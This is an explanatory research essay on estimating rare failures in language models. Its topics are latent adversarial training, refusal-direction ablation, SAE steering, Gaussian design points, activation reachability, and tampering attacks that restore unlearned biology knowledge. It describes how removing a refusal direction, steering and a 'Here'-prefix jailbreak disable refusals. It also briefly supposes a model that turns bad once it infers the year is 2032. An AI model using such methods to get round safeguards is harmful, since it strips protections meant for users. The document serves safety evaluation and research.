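Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends mostly on a single direction in activation space. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can disable most refusals by removing that direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, asked whether LAT changes this. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

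They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones, took the difference in activations within each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
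| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The paper describes LAT's representation as more concentrated, but also as more complex and harder to capture with a single direction. The table shows how both can be true. Two directions account for about three quarters of the variation after LAT, compared with only about half in the other models. But the variation is spread more evenly between those two directions, because the second has become four times as important.

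One might expect a model that relies on two directions to survive the removal of one. To test this, Abbas and colleagues calculated a refusal direction r of length 1 from the average difference at layer 14, and replaced every activation x with

x − r(r·x),

which removes the component along r. After each model lost its own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the standard model 20.4% and the model trained on embedding perturbations 38.1%. The first two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so LAT was not clearly worse than standard training, but it was certainly no better. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective one to remove from the other two models.

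The second direction evidently does little to preserve refusals. It may reflect something other than harmfulness, since the two sets of instructions also differ in topic. LAT also trains against small perturbations of activations at one layer, whereas removing a direction at every layer and token position is a much larger change. A model can therefore resist every perturbation in its training ball and still be easy to disable with a perturbation outside it.

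### Steering with sparse features

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects its activations while it runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders for this. These are small networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to correspond to a more specific feature of the text than a coordinate of the original activation does.

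CC-Delta compares the words of a harmful request on their own with the same words inside a jailbreak. It picks out the features that the jailbreak consistently changes and shifts them back by their average change. For fixed settings, this amounts to adding one constant vector to the activation, chosen to undo the effect of typical jailbreaks. LAT instead trains a model to withstand any added vector up to a certain length.

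Across four models and 13 kinds of jailbreak, neither method was consistently better. On Llama 3.1 8B, CC-Delta was about as safe as LAT and preserved much more of the model's ordinary ability. On the other three models, LAT was safer. The LAT models had about twice as much training data, which may explain part of their lead. CC-Delta is more practical in that an operator can adjust its strength at any time, whereas training with LAT fixes the balance between safety and ability.

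### A factor of safety

Stephen Casper has compared latent attacks to the factor of safety in engineering. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes may design it to carry 20, which is a factor of 2. The extra strength covers loads and weaknesses that nobody foresaw. Similarly, a developer can train and test a model under perturbations stronger than any that a prompt is likely to cause.

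The comparison captures the purpose of LAT well, but a factor of safety differs from a reliability index because it compares two typical values and leaves out their uncertainty. Suppose the bridge's strength and its load are independent and normally distributed, with means of 20 and 10 tonnes. If their standard deviations are 1.5 and 2 tonnes, the margin between them has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 tonnes. The reliability index β is then 10/2.5 = 4, and the probability of failure is 0.003%. If both standard deviations double, β falls to 2 and the probability of failure rises to 2.3%, but the factor of safety is still 2.

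For a language model, the strength would be the largest perturbation the model withstands, and the load would be the displacement that real attacks cause. If a model withstood every perturbation up to length 6 and known jailbreaks moved its activations by at most 2, the safety factor would be 3. Calculating β would also require a probability distribution over the size and direction of those displacements. LAT alone provides neither the safety factor nor β. Its gradient search can't prove that a model withstands every perturbation up to a given length, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

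## The most probable failing activation under a Gaussian model

A reliability index for activations requires a probability distribution over them. The simplest candidate is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations from random prompts. Wu and Hilton started from this model in Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which they tested on the same small transformers and random prompts as their two samplers, ITGIS and MHIS. A failure is again a prompt for which a chosen target token has the highest logit, but QLD looks for a failing activation without needing a failing prompt. The point it computes is a design point, though the paper doesn't use that engineering term.

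### A failure region with flat sides

QLD works with v, the last activation before the model calculates its logits, which contains 512 numbers in these models. The model has a vector wᵢ of the same size for every vocabulary entry, and the logit of token i is wᵢ·v. The target token t therefore beats token i if

(w_t − wᵢ)·v ≥ 0.

The activations that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. With 48,262 vocabulary entries, the failure region S is the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces. Anyone who has the vectors wᵢ can check whether an activation lies in S without running the model.

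The next step is whitening. QLD runs the model on n = 65,536 random prompts, calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of v, and finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ. The whitened activation

u = A⁻¹(v − μ)

has mean zero and identity covariance. The condition for beating token i becomes

(w_t − wᵢ)·(Au + μ) ≥ 0,

which still describes a half-space. If token i normally beats the target, the distance from the origin to the plane is token i's average lead over the target divided by the standard deviation of that lead. For example, if "the" leads by 8 on average with a standard deviation of 2, its plane is 4 from the origin. The target has to beat every token at once, so the nearest point of S is at least as far away as the furthest of these planes.

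The point u* is the shortest whitened vector for which the model outputs the target. It is the most probable failing activation under the Gaussian model, and its length is β.

### One design point and an upper bound

Engineers often have to worry about several competing design points. Here there can be only one, because S is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose two points u₁ and u₂ in S were both at the minimum distance β. Their midpoint would also be in S, and its squared length would be

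‖(u₁ + u₂)/2‖² = β² − ‖u₁ − u₂‖²/4.

This is less than β² unless u₁ and u₂ are the same point.

Convexity also makes Φ(−β) an upper bound. Take any other failing point u. The line from u* to u lies in S, so no point on it is closer to the origin than u*. For every s between 0 and 1,

‖u* + s(u − u*)‖² − β² = 2s u*·(u − u*) + s²‖u − u*‖² ≥ 0.

Dividing by s and letting s shrink to zero gives u*·u ≥ β². If d = u*/β is the direction of the design point, every failing activation therefore satisfies d·u ≥ β. When u is standard normal, d·u is too, and so

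P ≤ Φ(−β).

The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. If the boundary were a single flat plane, 10⁻⁵ would correspond to β ≈ 4.3 and 10⁻⁹ to β ≈ 6.0. In this range, small errors in β cause large errors in the estimated probability. For example, estimating β as 5.4 instead of 6.0 makes the failure appear 34 times more probable.

The bound can also be very loose. Suppose a failure requires the first coordinate of u to be at least β and ten other coordinates to be positive. The ten extra conditions don't move the design point, which is still at distance β along the first axis, but they divide the probability by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 48,261 conditions, a large gap is quite possible.

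A more serious problem is that whitening does not make the data Gaussian. Let u₁ now be a standard normal number and u₂ = (u₁² − 1)/√2. Both have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated, so the pair is already white. If the system fails when both are at least 3, the design point is (3, 3), β is 4.24 and Φ(−β) is 0.000011. But u₂ is at least 3 whenever u₁ is, so the true failure probability is Φ(−3) = 0.00135. This is about 120 times the supposed upper bound Φ(−β), even though the failure region is convex. Without the Gaussian assumption, the mean and covariance guarantee only that P is at most 1/(1 + β²), which is 2.7% for β = 6.

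### Finding the nearest point

Wu and Hilton search for u* by repeated projection. If the current point x violates a condition c·u ≥ k, the nearest point that satisfies it is

x + c(k − c·x)/‖c‖².

The program picks a violated condition at random, makes this move, and repeats until x satisfies every condition. This finds a point in S, but not necessarily the shortest one. The program therefore multiplies x by 0.99 whenever it reaches S during the first 200 steps, which pulls it towards the origin and usually out of S. After those 200 steps, the program returns the first x that lies in S.

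The shrinking makes sense because u* is the only point of S that returns to itself when shrunk by 1% and then moved to the nearest point of S. Random projections only approximate that move, since each one corrects a single condition and may break others. The returned point is therefore, if anything, somewhat too far from the origin, which would make β too large and Φ(−β) too small. A standard convex solver could find u* to any desired accuracy. After the experiments, Wu and Hilton found minor bugs in the program's tolerance for small violations, but they don't expect these to have affected the results.

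### Recombining two parts of an activation

QLD keeps the direction d of the design point and discards its length. It splits each of the 65,536 whitened activations into a part along d and a part at right angles to it:

a = d(d·u), b = u − a.

It then treats a and b as independent, so it can combine the a from one prompt with the b from any other. This gives n², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations, and it estimates P as the share that lie in S. The smallest nonzero estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary sampling with the same prompts.

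Convexity makes the counting fast because the program doesn't have to check all 4.3 billion pairs individually. For a fixed b, the values of a that produce a failure form a single interval, because a straight line can enter and leave a convex region only once. The program calculates the ends of this interval, then uses a sorted list of the a values to count how many fall between them.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton calculate it for two standard normal numbers and a flat boundary. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, their formula gives roughly 32,000 samples if a and b contribute equally, 100,000 if b counts twice as much as a, and a billion if only a matters. Recombination doesn't help in the last case, because each a fails or succeeds regardless of which b it is paired with.

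This makes the design point a slightly odd choice of direction for QLD. If S were a single half-space, d would be perpendicular to its boundary, a alone would determine whether a sample lies in S, and QLD would be no better than ordinary sampling. The best direction would then be at 45 degrees to d. The design point helps QLD least when the boundary is flat, which is when the first-order estimate Φ(−β) is most accurate.

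In the models, however, b has 511 dimensions and a has only one, so a would have almost no influence in most directions. Wu and Hilton wanted an unusually important direction to make up for this. They also tried the direction that raises the target's logit fastest and the direction of the average failing point under the Gaussian, but chose the design point after some initial experiments.

### How well QLD worked

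Wu and Hilton tested a simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. If the gap has a negative mean m and standard deviation s, the Gaussian reaches zero with probability Φ(m/s). The ratio −m/s is a reliability index for the logit margin, like the index for the bridge's margin between strength and load. They replaced Φ with a similar curve whose four constants they fitted to the reference probabilities.

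The table gives the average losses over the eight kinds of prompt, on the same scale as for the samplers.

| Model | Best constant guess | Gaussian baseline | QLD | Better of ITGIS and MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian baseline was barely better than guessing the same number every time. QLD did much better on the one-layer model, but its advantage shrank as the models grew.

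QLD's performance also varied with the prompts. For Spanish words on the one-layer model, its loss was 1.56, lower than either sampler's. On the four-layer model, its loss for English words was 1.57, compared with 2.70 for a constant guess. For hexadecimal strings, however, its loss was 2.43, compared with 2.48 for a constant guess.

The comparison by model calls is a little unfair to QLD, which uses the same activations for every target token, while each sampler needs a fresh run for each one. For 256 targets, QLD needs 65,536 prompts in total instead of about 17 million.

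With many more than its usual 65,536 samples, QLD became more accurate but plateaued at a level still worse than the samplers. An uneven split between a and b should stop mattering once there are enough samples, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption that the two parts are independent. Whitening only ensures that they are uncorrelated. In the example with u₂ = (u₁² − 1)/√2, multiplying the separate chances that u₁ and u₂ reach 3 gives 0.00003, while the chance that both do is 0.00135. This 45-fold underestimate would remain with any number of samples.

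Hilton (2025) explained in *Low probability estimation* that QLD grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. A Gaussian that fitted the bulk of the distribution did not describe its tails well, and the useful part of the idea turned out to be the split into two pieces. This weakens the case for reading β as a probability, since β is supposed to summarize the tail.

### Estimates without a failing prompt

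The main argument for methods like QLD is that they can estimate the probability of failures that are too hard to find, like the SHA-256 hash in Wu and Hilton's example. Treating the hash's bits as independent coin flips immediately gives the right probability. QLD's recombination uses a limited version of this idea. If the failure were a particular sequence of 32 output bits, ordinary sampling would produce it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Each 16-bit half would turn up about once in 65,536 attempts, and combining the halves would give a reasonable estimate without sampling a failing input.

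The gain grows with the number of parts. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a failure that occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whose product is 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary sampling would need around 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the same number. Multiplying the probabilities relies on the conditions being independent, which someone has to establish by examining the model's internal workings.

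Hilton applied this to a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester would have to write documents convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour. But suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail, such as the name of the president, and the bad behaviour starts when all three are active. Someone who found this structure could estimate the probability that all three are active on randomly varied documents, even if no sampled document activated more than one.

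An estimate based on activations could also be useful in training, because it could give a training signal before anyone has found a failing prompt. If developers instead train a model to lower a sampler's estimate, they are training it on failing prompts, which is ordinary adversarial training. Latent adversarial training has a similar aim to the activation-based approach, but it lowers the loss at the worst perturbation instead of the estimated probability of failure.

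I would put more weight on the hash example than on QLD's scores.

The tests targeted single tokens in very small models, where searching for a failing prompt is fairly easy, so the conditions were the best ones for the samplers. However, the example shows only that a better method must exist for some failures. QLD itself could not estimate the probability of a full 256-bit hash, because each half would still be far too rare to observe.

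### The most probable point depends on the coordinates

Even with a perfect model of the activations, the most probable failing point depends on the coordinates we use to describe them. Let x be a standard normal variable, and suppose the system fails if x ≤ −2 or x ≥ 2.1. Among the failing points, −2 has the highest density because it is nearest zero.

Now describe the same system by y = e^(−x). Stretching a region spreads its probability over a greater length and so lowers the density there, while compressing it has the opposite effect. The density of y is

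φ(x)/|dy/dx| = φ(x)eˣ.

| | x = −2 | x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in terms of x | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Value of y | 7.39 | 0.12 |
| Density in terms of y | 0.0073 | 0.359 |
| Distance from the mean of y, in standard deviations | 2.66 | 0.71 |
| Probability of failing on this side | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The failing point with the highest density is now the one at x = 2.1, by a factor of 49, although no probability has changed. This point belongs to the less probable of the two ways to fail. Whitening y doesn't help, because it gives β = 0.71 instead of 2. The resulting estimate of the failure probability, Φ(−0.71), is 24%, while the true probability is 4.1%.

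Whitening removes the effect of any *linear* change of coordinates. Replacing v with Bv + c, where B is an invertible matrix, only rotates the whitened activations, so their lengths stay the same. The full engineering transformation, Φ⁻¹(F(·)), would also correct the distance in the example, because applying it to y gives −x and puts the nearest failure back at distance 2. But it requires the whole distribution F, including its tails. With 65,536 activations, we can estimate the mean and covariance well but know almost nothing directly about events rarer than one in 65,536, which determine β here.

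The choice of layer matters because each layer of a language model is a nonlinear function of the one before, so moving between layers changes coordinates, like going from x to y. Gaussians fitted at different layers may give design points that describe different failures, and their values of β aren't directly comparable. The failure probability is the same at both layers because the prompts and outputs are the same.

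The last layer is convenient because the failure region there is convex and only one token position matters. At an earlier layer, the output depends on the activations at every position, so a prompt of 30 tokens would have 15,360 numbers to model instead of 512. The failure region would no longer be an intersection of half-spaces, and a search could stop at a failing point that is nearest only locally. But an earlier layer may distinguish causes of failure that look alike at the last layer. Hilton acknowledged that QLD uses only the last layer and hoped for methods that make more use of the intermediate ones.

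### Following a Gaussian through the network

One can also start from a distribution of inputs and work out how each layer changes it, instead of choosing one layer. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a simple version. The method starts with a Gaussian over the inputs, calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's output, and replaces the true distribution of that output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Among all Gaussians, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution it replaces. The method repeats this step at each later layer until it reaches the network's output.

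The closest Gaussian matches the mean and covariance, which keeps typical behaviour roughly right, but it can still give poor estimates of the probability of rare events. ReLU, a common function inside neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input is standard normal, its output has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584. A Gaussian with these values gives a 25% chance of a negative output, which ReLU never produces. For outputs above 3, it gives a probability of 0.000004, about 320 times below the true value of 0.00135.

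A second problem remains even if the distribution used to model each layer is much more accurate than a Gaussian. Suppose h is a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 about equally often and looks random. The first layer passes on x and y = h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y, so the output is always 1. But a model of the activations that can't capture the relationship between x and h(x) must treat y and the second h(x) as independent coin flips, so it estimates that the output is 1 only half the time.

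The Alignment Research Center calls this forgetting, because the distribution at a layer doesn't include how the earlier layers computed its values. The errors can also multiply. If a network made 20 such checks with different functions, the estimated probability of all of them passing would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even though they always pass. The center proposes modeling all layers together, so that the estimate can account for both layers calculating the same quantity. But a joint model can then assign probability to sets of activations that no input produces.

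### Corrections to the Gaussian

In 2026 the center found a way to improve on the Gaussian for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over standard normal inputs from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

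The method tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how a distribution departs from one. For example, the ReLU output described above has a third cumulant of 0.33, which reflects its long upper tail.

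The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input, which are zero except for the variances of 1.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it updates the cumulants up to a chosen order K. This step introduces no new error.
3. At each ReLU, it approximates the function by a series of polynomials (a Hermite expansion) and uses the first few terms to calculate the new cumulants.
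4. At the output, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

Wide layers help because each neuron sums many weakly related inputs, which makes the sum nearly Gaussian. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n in a network of width n, so the neglected terms shrink as the network gets wider. But a neuron's variance does not shrink, so the method needs extra terms for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without these terms, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

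With them, the mean squared error is of order 1/n^K for a fixed number of layers. Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small target errors, their best algorithm is faster than ordinary sampling by a factor of order n. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, it was about 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for those with four. For networks with eight, it became worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because Wu and colleagues made little attempt to optimize the code.

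They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. With K = 3, the cumulant method took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The cumulant method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every other method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower. This is a much better result in the tail than QLD's, but on a far simpler kind of network.

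Depth is still a weakness of the cumulant method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error for L hidden layers of width n is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited the public to find better algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the second used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep. This lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, its value in the four-layer networks on which the cumulant method had clearly beaten sampling.

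### Trained networks

Training is a bigger obstacle, because it can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three features each take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the first two. Any two are independent, so their covariances are zero. A method that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and estimate that their product is −1 half the time, when it is always 1. The third-order cumulant reveals the relationship, but a trained network could combine 20 features in the same way, and tracking every cumulant of order 20 would be infeasible.

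The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* therefore suggests giving the method "advice" about which higher-order departures from the Gaussian matter, and updating this advice at every training step. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the goal as a process that detects structure as training creates it, uses that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and trains the model to lower the estimate. In a first test of training with such estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a small random network to imitate another. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

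This programme is based on a conjecture, which the center calls the matching sampling principle, that whenever random sampling can estimate an average, some method that reasons from the structure of the computation can do at least as well, possibly with advice. The center had also conjectured that such a method could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger conjecture is true for several problems but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. It does not affect the original principle, which only requires the method to match sampling.

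None of this newer work looks for a design point. The cumulant method returns only a probability, so it avoids the problem of coordinates but gives a developer no failing activation to inspect. QLD produces a specific activation but uses only its direction.

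## Whether a failing activation corresponds to any prompt

QLD can find the most probable failing activation without finding a failing prompt, but that activation may not come from any prompt. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, and each gives one activation at a given layer and position. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and any smooth density gives them a combined probability of zero.

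A smooth density can still be a good approximation when the possible values are separate points. The number of heads in 100 coin flips is always a whole number, and a normal distribution gives each whole number a probability of zero. But it gives a 2.87% chance of 60 or more heads (with the cutoff at 59.5), close to the true value of 2.84%. The approximation breaks down when the failure region fits between the points. If a system failed only when the count was between 59.2 and 59.8, it would never fail, but the normal distribution would give a failure probability of 0.8%.

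### How isolated the reachable activations are

The size of the gaps depends on prompt length. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, and the prompts' whitened activations are scattered like independent standard normal vectors. Two of them are then typically 91 apart. A random point would be about 73 from the nearest reachable activation with the 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and about 0.0001 away with all the prompts of 5,000 tokens. Real activations have far more structure, so counting prompts doesn't tell us how close a prompt can get to a given activation.

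Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. (Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.) "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix two prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their activations when the model has weights θ. The usual components of a language model make h an analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots.
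2. For any two prompts, there are weights that give them different activations, so h is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore make the two activations equal with probability zero. This also holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are finitely many pairs.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never squashes a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore preserves the result.

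Someone can still create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between activations, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured distances for 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found a similar increase in other models, but it mostly disappeared after correcting for the growing size of the activations, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that later layers separate prompts better.

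The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁰⁰ possible vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers and about 10²³⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 5,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share an activation. Such pairs seem to be very hard to find. Von Strauss found none in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number with 4 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations at every position of one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the second position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds each on average. It still works if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations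 at that position.

### Steered activations

SipIt can also test whether an altered activation is reachable. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, used it on activation steering, which adds a fixed vector v to a model's activations. They first proved three theorems, each of which holds almost surely:

- If v is random, the steered activation of one prompt never equals the ordinary activation of another, at any pair of positions.
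- The same is true if v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, which is how researchers usually choose it.
- If someone picks v so that the two activations do match at one position, they differ at the next.

When steering acts at one layer, the first theorem follows from a counting argument. For a given prompt, only finitely many steering vectors move its activation to another that some prompt can produce, and a random vector has probability zero of being one of them.

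The second theorem is harder to prove because v now comes from the model's own activations. If each set contained a single prompt, steering the second prompt by the difference in activations would produce exactly the first prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. They also assume that, at every position, at least two prompts in a set have different tokens. Chat prompts normally violate this assumption, which they call realistic, because chat models wrap every message in the same formatting tokens. The conclusion may well still hold, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the difference, but the published proof doesn't cover this case.

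Under the third theorem, a suitable vector can still reproduce a real prompt's activation at one position. This matters to a tester because the last position alone determines the next token.

Mishra and colleagues ran their experiments on chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested two steering vectors on ten prompts each, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

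This failure was almost inevitable. Only the first token affects the first activation, so prompts can produce at most as many different activations there as there are tokens in the vocabulary. If every chat begins with the same formatting token, they can produce only one, and adding any nonzero vector to it gives an activation that no chat prompt can produce. We therefore can't conclude anything from this failure about the last position, where the model begins its reply.

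Mishra and colleagues also looked at later positions, choosing the token with the nearest activation at each one. The steered activations stayed far from those of every token, whereas ordinary activations had a nearly exact match. But the nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, even under strong steering. With steering at one layer, the distance to the original prompt's activation is exactly the length of the added vector, so the plotted distances mostly reflect the steering strength. The model gave ordinary, unsteered replies to the reconstructed prompts, as expected, since they had hardly changed from the originals.

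In the more informative test, Mishra and colleagues used longer prompts from many-shot attacks, with up to 64 examples before the harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly with the number of examples.

Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. When the prompt contained the steered reply and an instruction to copy it, the Llama model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. An optimized prefix of up to 15 free vectors, which didn't have to be the embeddings of real tokens, also failed to reproduce the steered replies, so the restriction to real tokens was not the only obstacle in that test.

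### Failing without a match

A prompt can cause the same failure without matching the steered activation, because its activation only has to fall in the failure region. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model fails whenever the first is −2 or less. The original prompt's activation is (1, 0), and steering moves it to (−3, 0), where the model fails. The model also fails on a jailbreak prompt whose activation is (−2.5, 40), even though that is about 40 from the steered activation and the original is only 4 from it.

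The many-shot prompts may be a case of this. The measured distances are good evidence that those jailbreaks don't work by recreating the steered state, but they can't rule out that the failure region contains some prompts. Measuring how far each prompt moves the activation along the steering direction would help more with that question.

A near match between a prompt's activation and a failing activation could also be enough. If every activation within a distance ρ of the failing activation also fails, then so does any prompt whose activation is within that distance. The design point gives no such guarantee because it lies on the boundary of the failure region, where ρ is zero, so even a prompt whose activation is very close to it may be safe. A point deeper inside the region would be less probable under the Gaussian, but its ρ would be larger, so the guarantee would cover prompts farther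 from it. At the last layer, where the region has flat sides, ρ is the distance to the nearest side. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

Their theorems do show that successful steering doesn't *prove* that a prompt could do the same. Their main example is an attack that makes the model begin its reply with the word "Here". On Llama 3 8B, it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 3.8% to 92.8%, and steering raised it to 99.0%. On a version trained with LAT, the attack never worked, while steering worked 91% of the time. (These figures count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer.)

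In the other six models, however, both attacks succeeded on at least 77% of requests, so successful steering was a correct warning that text attacks could work too. The warning may have been partly right even for the LAT model, since Sheshadri and colleagues had manually found jailbreaks that still worked on a model trained this way.

Testers could also make steering more like prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of an instruction in the prompt as a kind of steering, and finds that popular steering methods don't reproduce it faithfully, since the effect varies from token to token while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. A method that estimates the strength for each token from the activations did better than existing ones, though it couldn't represent the more complex instructions in IFEval. Perturbations learned from real prompts seem a better guide to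 what prompts can do than a ball of arbitrary vectors, but they would miss any attack that works in a new way.

### The consistency dilemma

The Alignment Research Center argues that excluding unreachable activations from the probability model brings back the search for failing inputs that the method was supposed to avoid. If a model of all the activations in a network at once gives positive probability only to sets of activations that some input produces, it amounts to a distribution over inputs. Its estimate of the failure probability is then exactly right for that distribution, and it can be above zero only if the distribution includes a failing input.

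The center's example is a function that returns 0 or 1 for each of N inputs. There is a 50% chance that it always returns 0 and a 50% chance that it returns 1 for exactly one input, and working out which is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 on a random input is

½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

No consistent model can produce this answer. For any particular function, the true probability is either 0 or 1/N, and a model that can't find the special input will generally have to output 0.

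The alternative is to allow sets of activations that no input produces, but then the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the earlier network, which calculates h(x) twice, does something catastrophic if the two results differ. The results never differ, but a model that treats them as independent would predict a catastrophe half the time. A trained network might contain a similar check, since Fornasiere and colleagues found that language models can often detect noise in their activations.

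QLD takes this second option when it combines parts of activations from different prompts. Its estimates are useful if most of the combinations resemble activations that some prompt could produce, but misleading if most of the failures come from combinations that don't.

The center tentatively proposes doing without a full probability distribution. An estimate could instead come from a few summary quantities, such as means and covariances, even if no distribution has exactly those values. The estimator would at least have detected no contradiction among them. This seems reasonable for estimating a probability, but without a density there is no most probable failing activation, and therefore no design point.

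### Tampering as a conservative test

Activations that no prompt can produce are less of a problem if the aim is to be cautious. As in relaxed adversarial training, a model that withstands an attacker who can change activations or weights as well as prompts should also withstand one who can change only prompts. This reasoning is compatible with the theorems about steering because it applies only to models that pass the test, and a model that fails may still be safe against prompts.

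Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, checked how well this works in practice. They used eight methods to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. With one published model, this made 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six kinds of tampering:

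- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which deletes the least important 15% of the weights
- fine-tuning on unrelated text
- two kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts, one that adjusts all the weights and one that trains a small set of added weights.

The measure of success was the rise in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge. None of the removal methods involved training against the prompt attacks, so those attacks stood in for ones a developer hasn't foreseen.

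On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack, which most of the research team had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The paper reports that the other four kinds of tampering correlate with the success of prompt attacks across models. The figures below come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The first column of numbers shows the correlation with the best prompt attack on each model, and the other columns compare each kind of tampering with all the prompt attacks.

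| Tampering | Correlation | Prompt attacks it beat | Average relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
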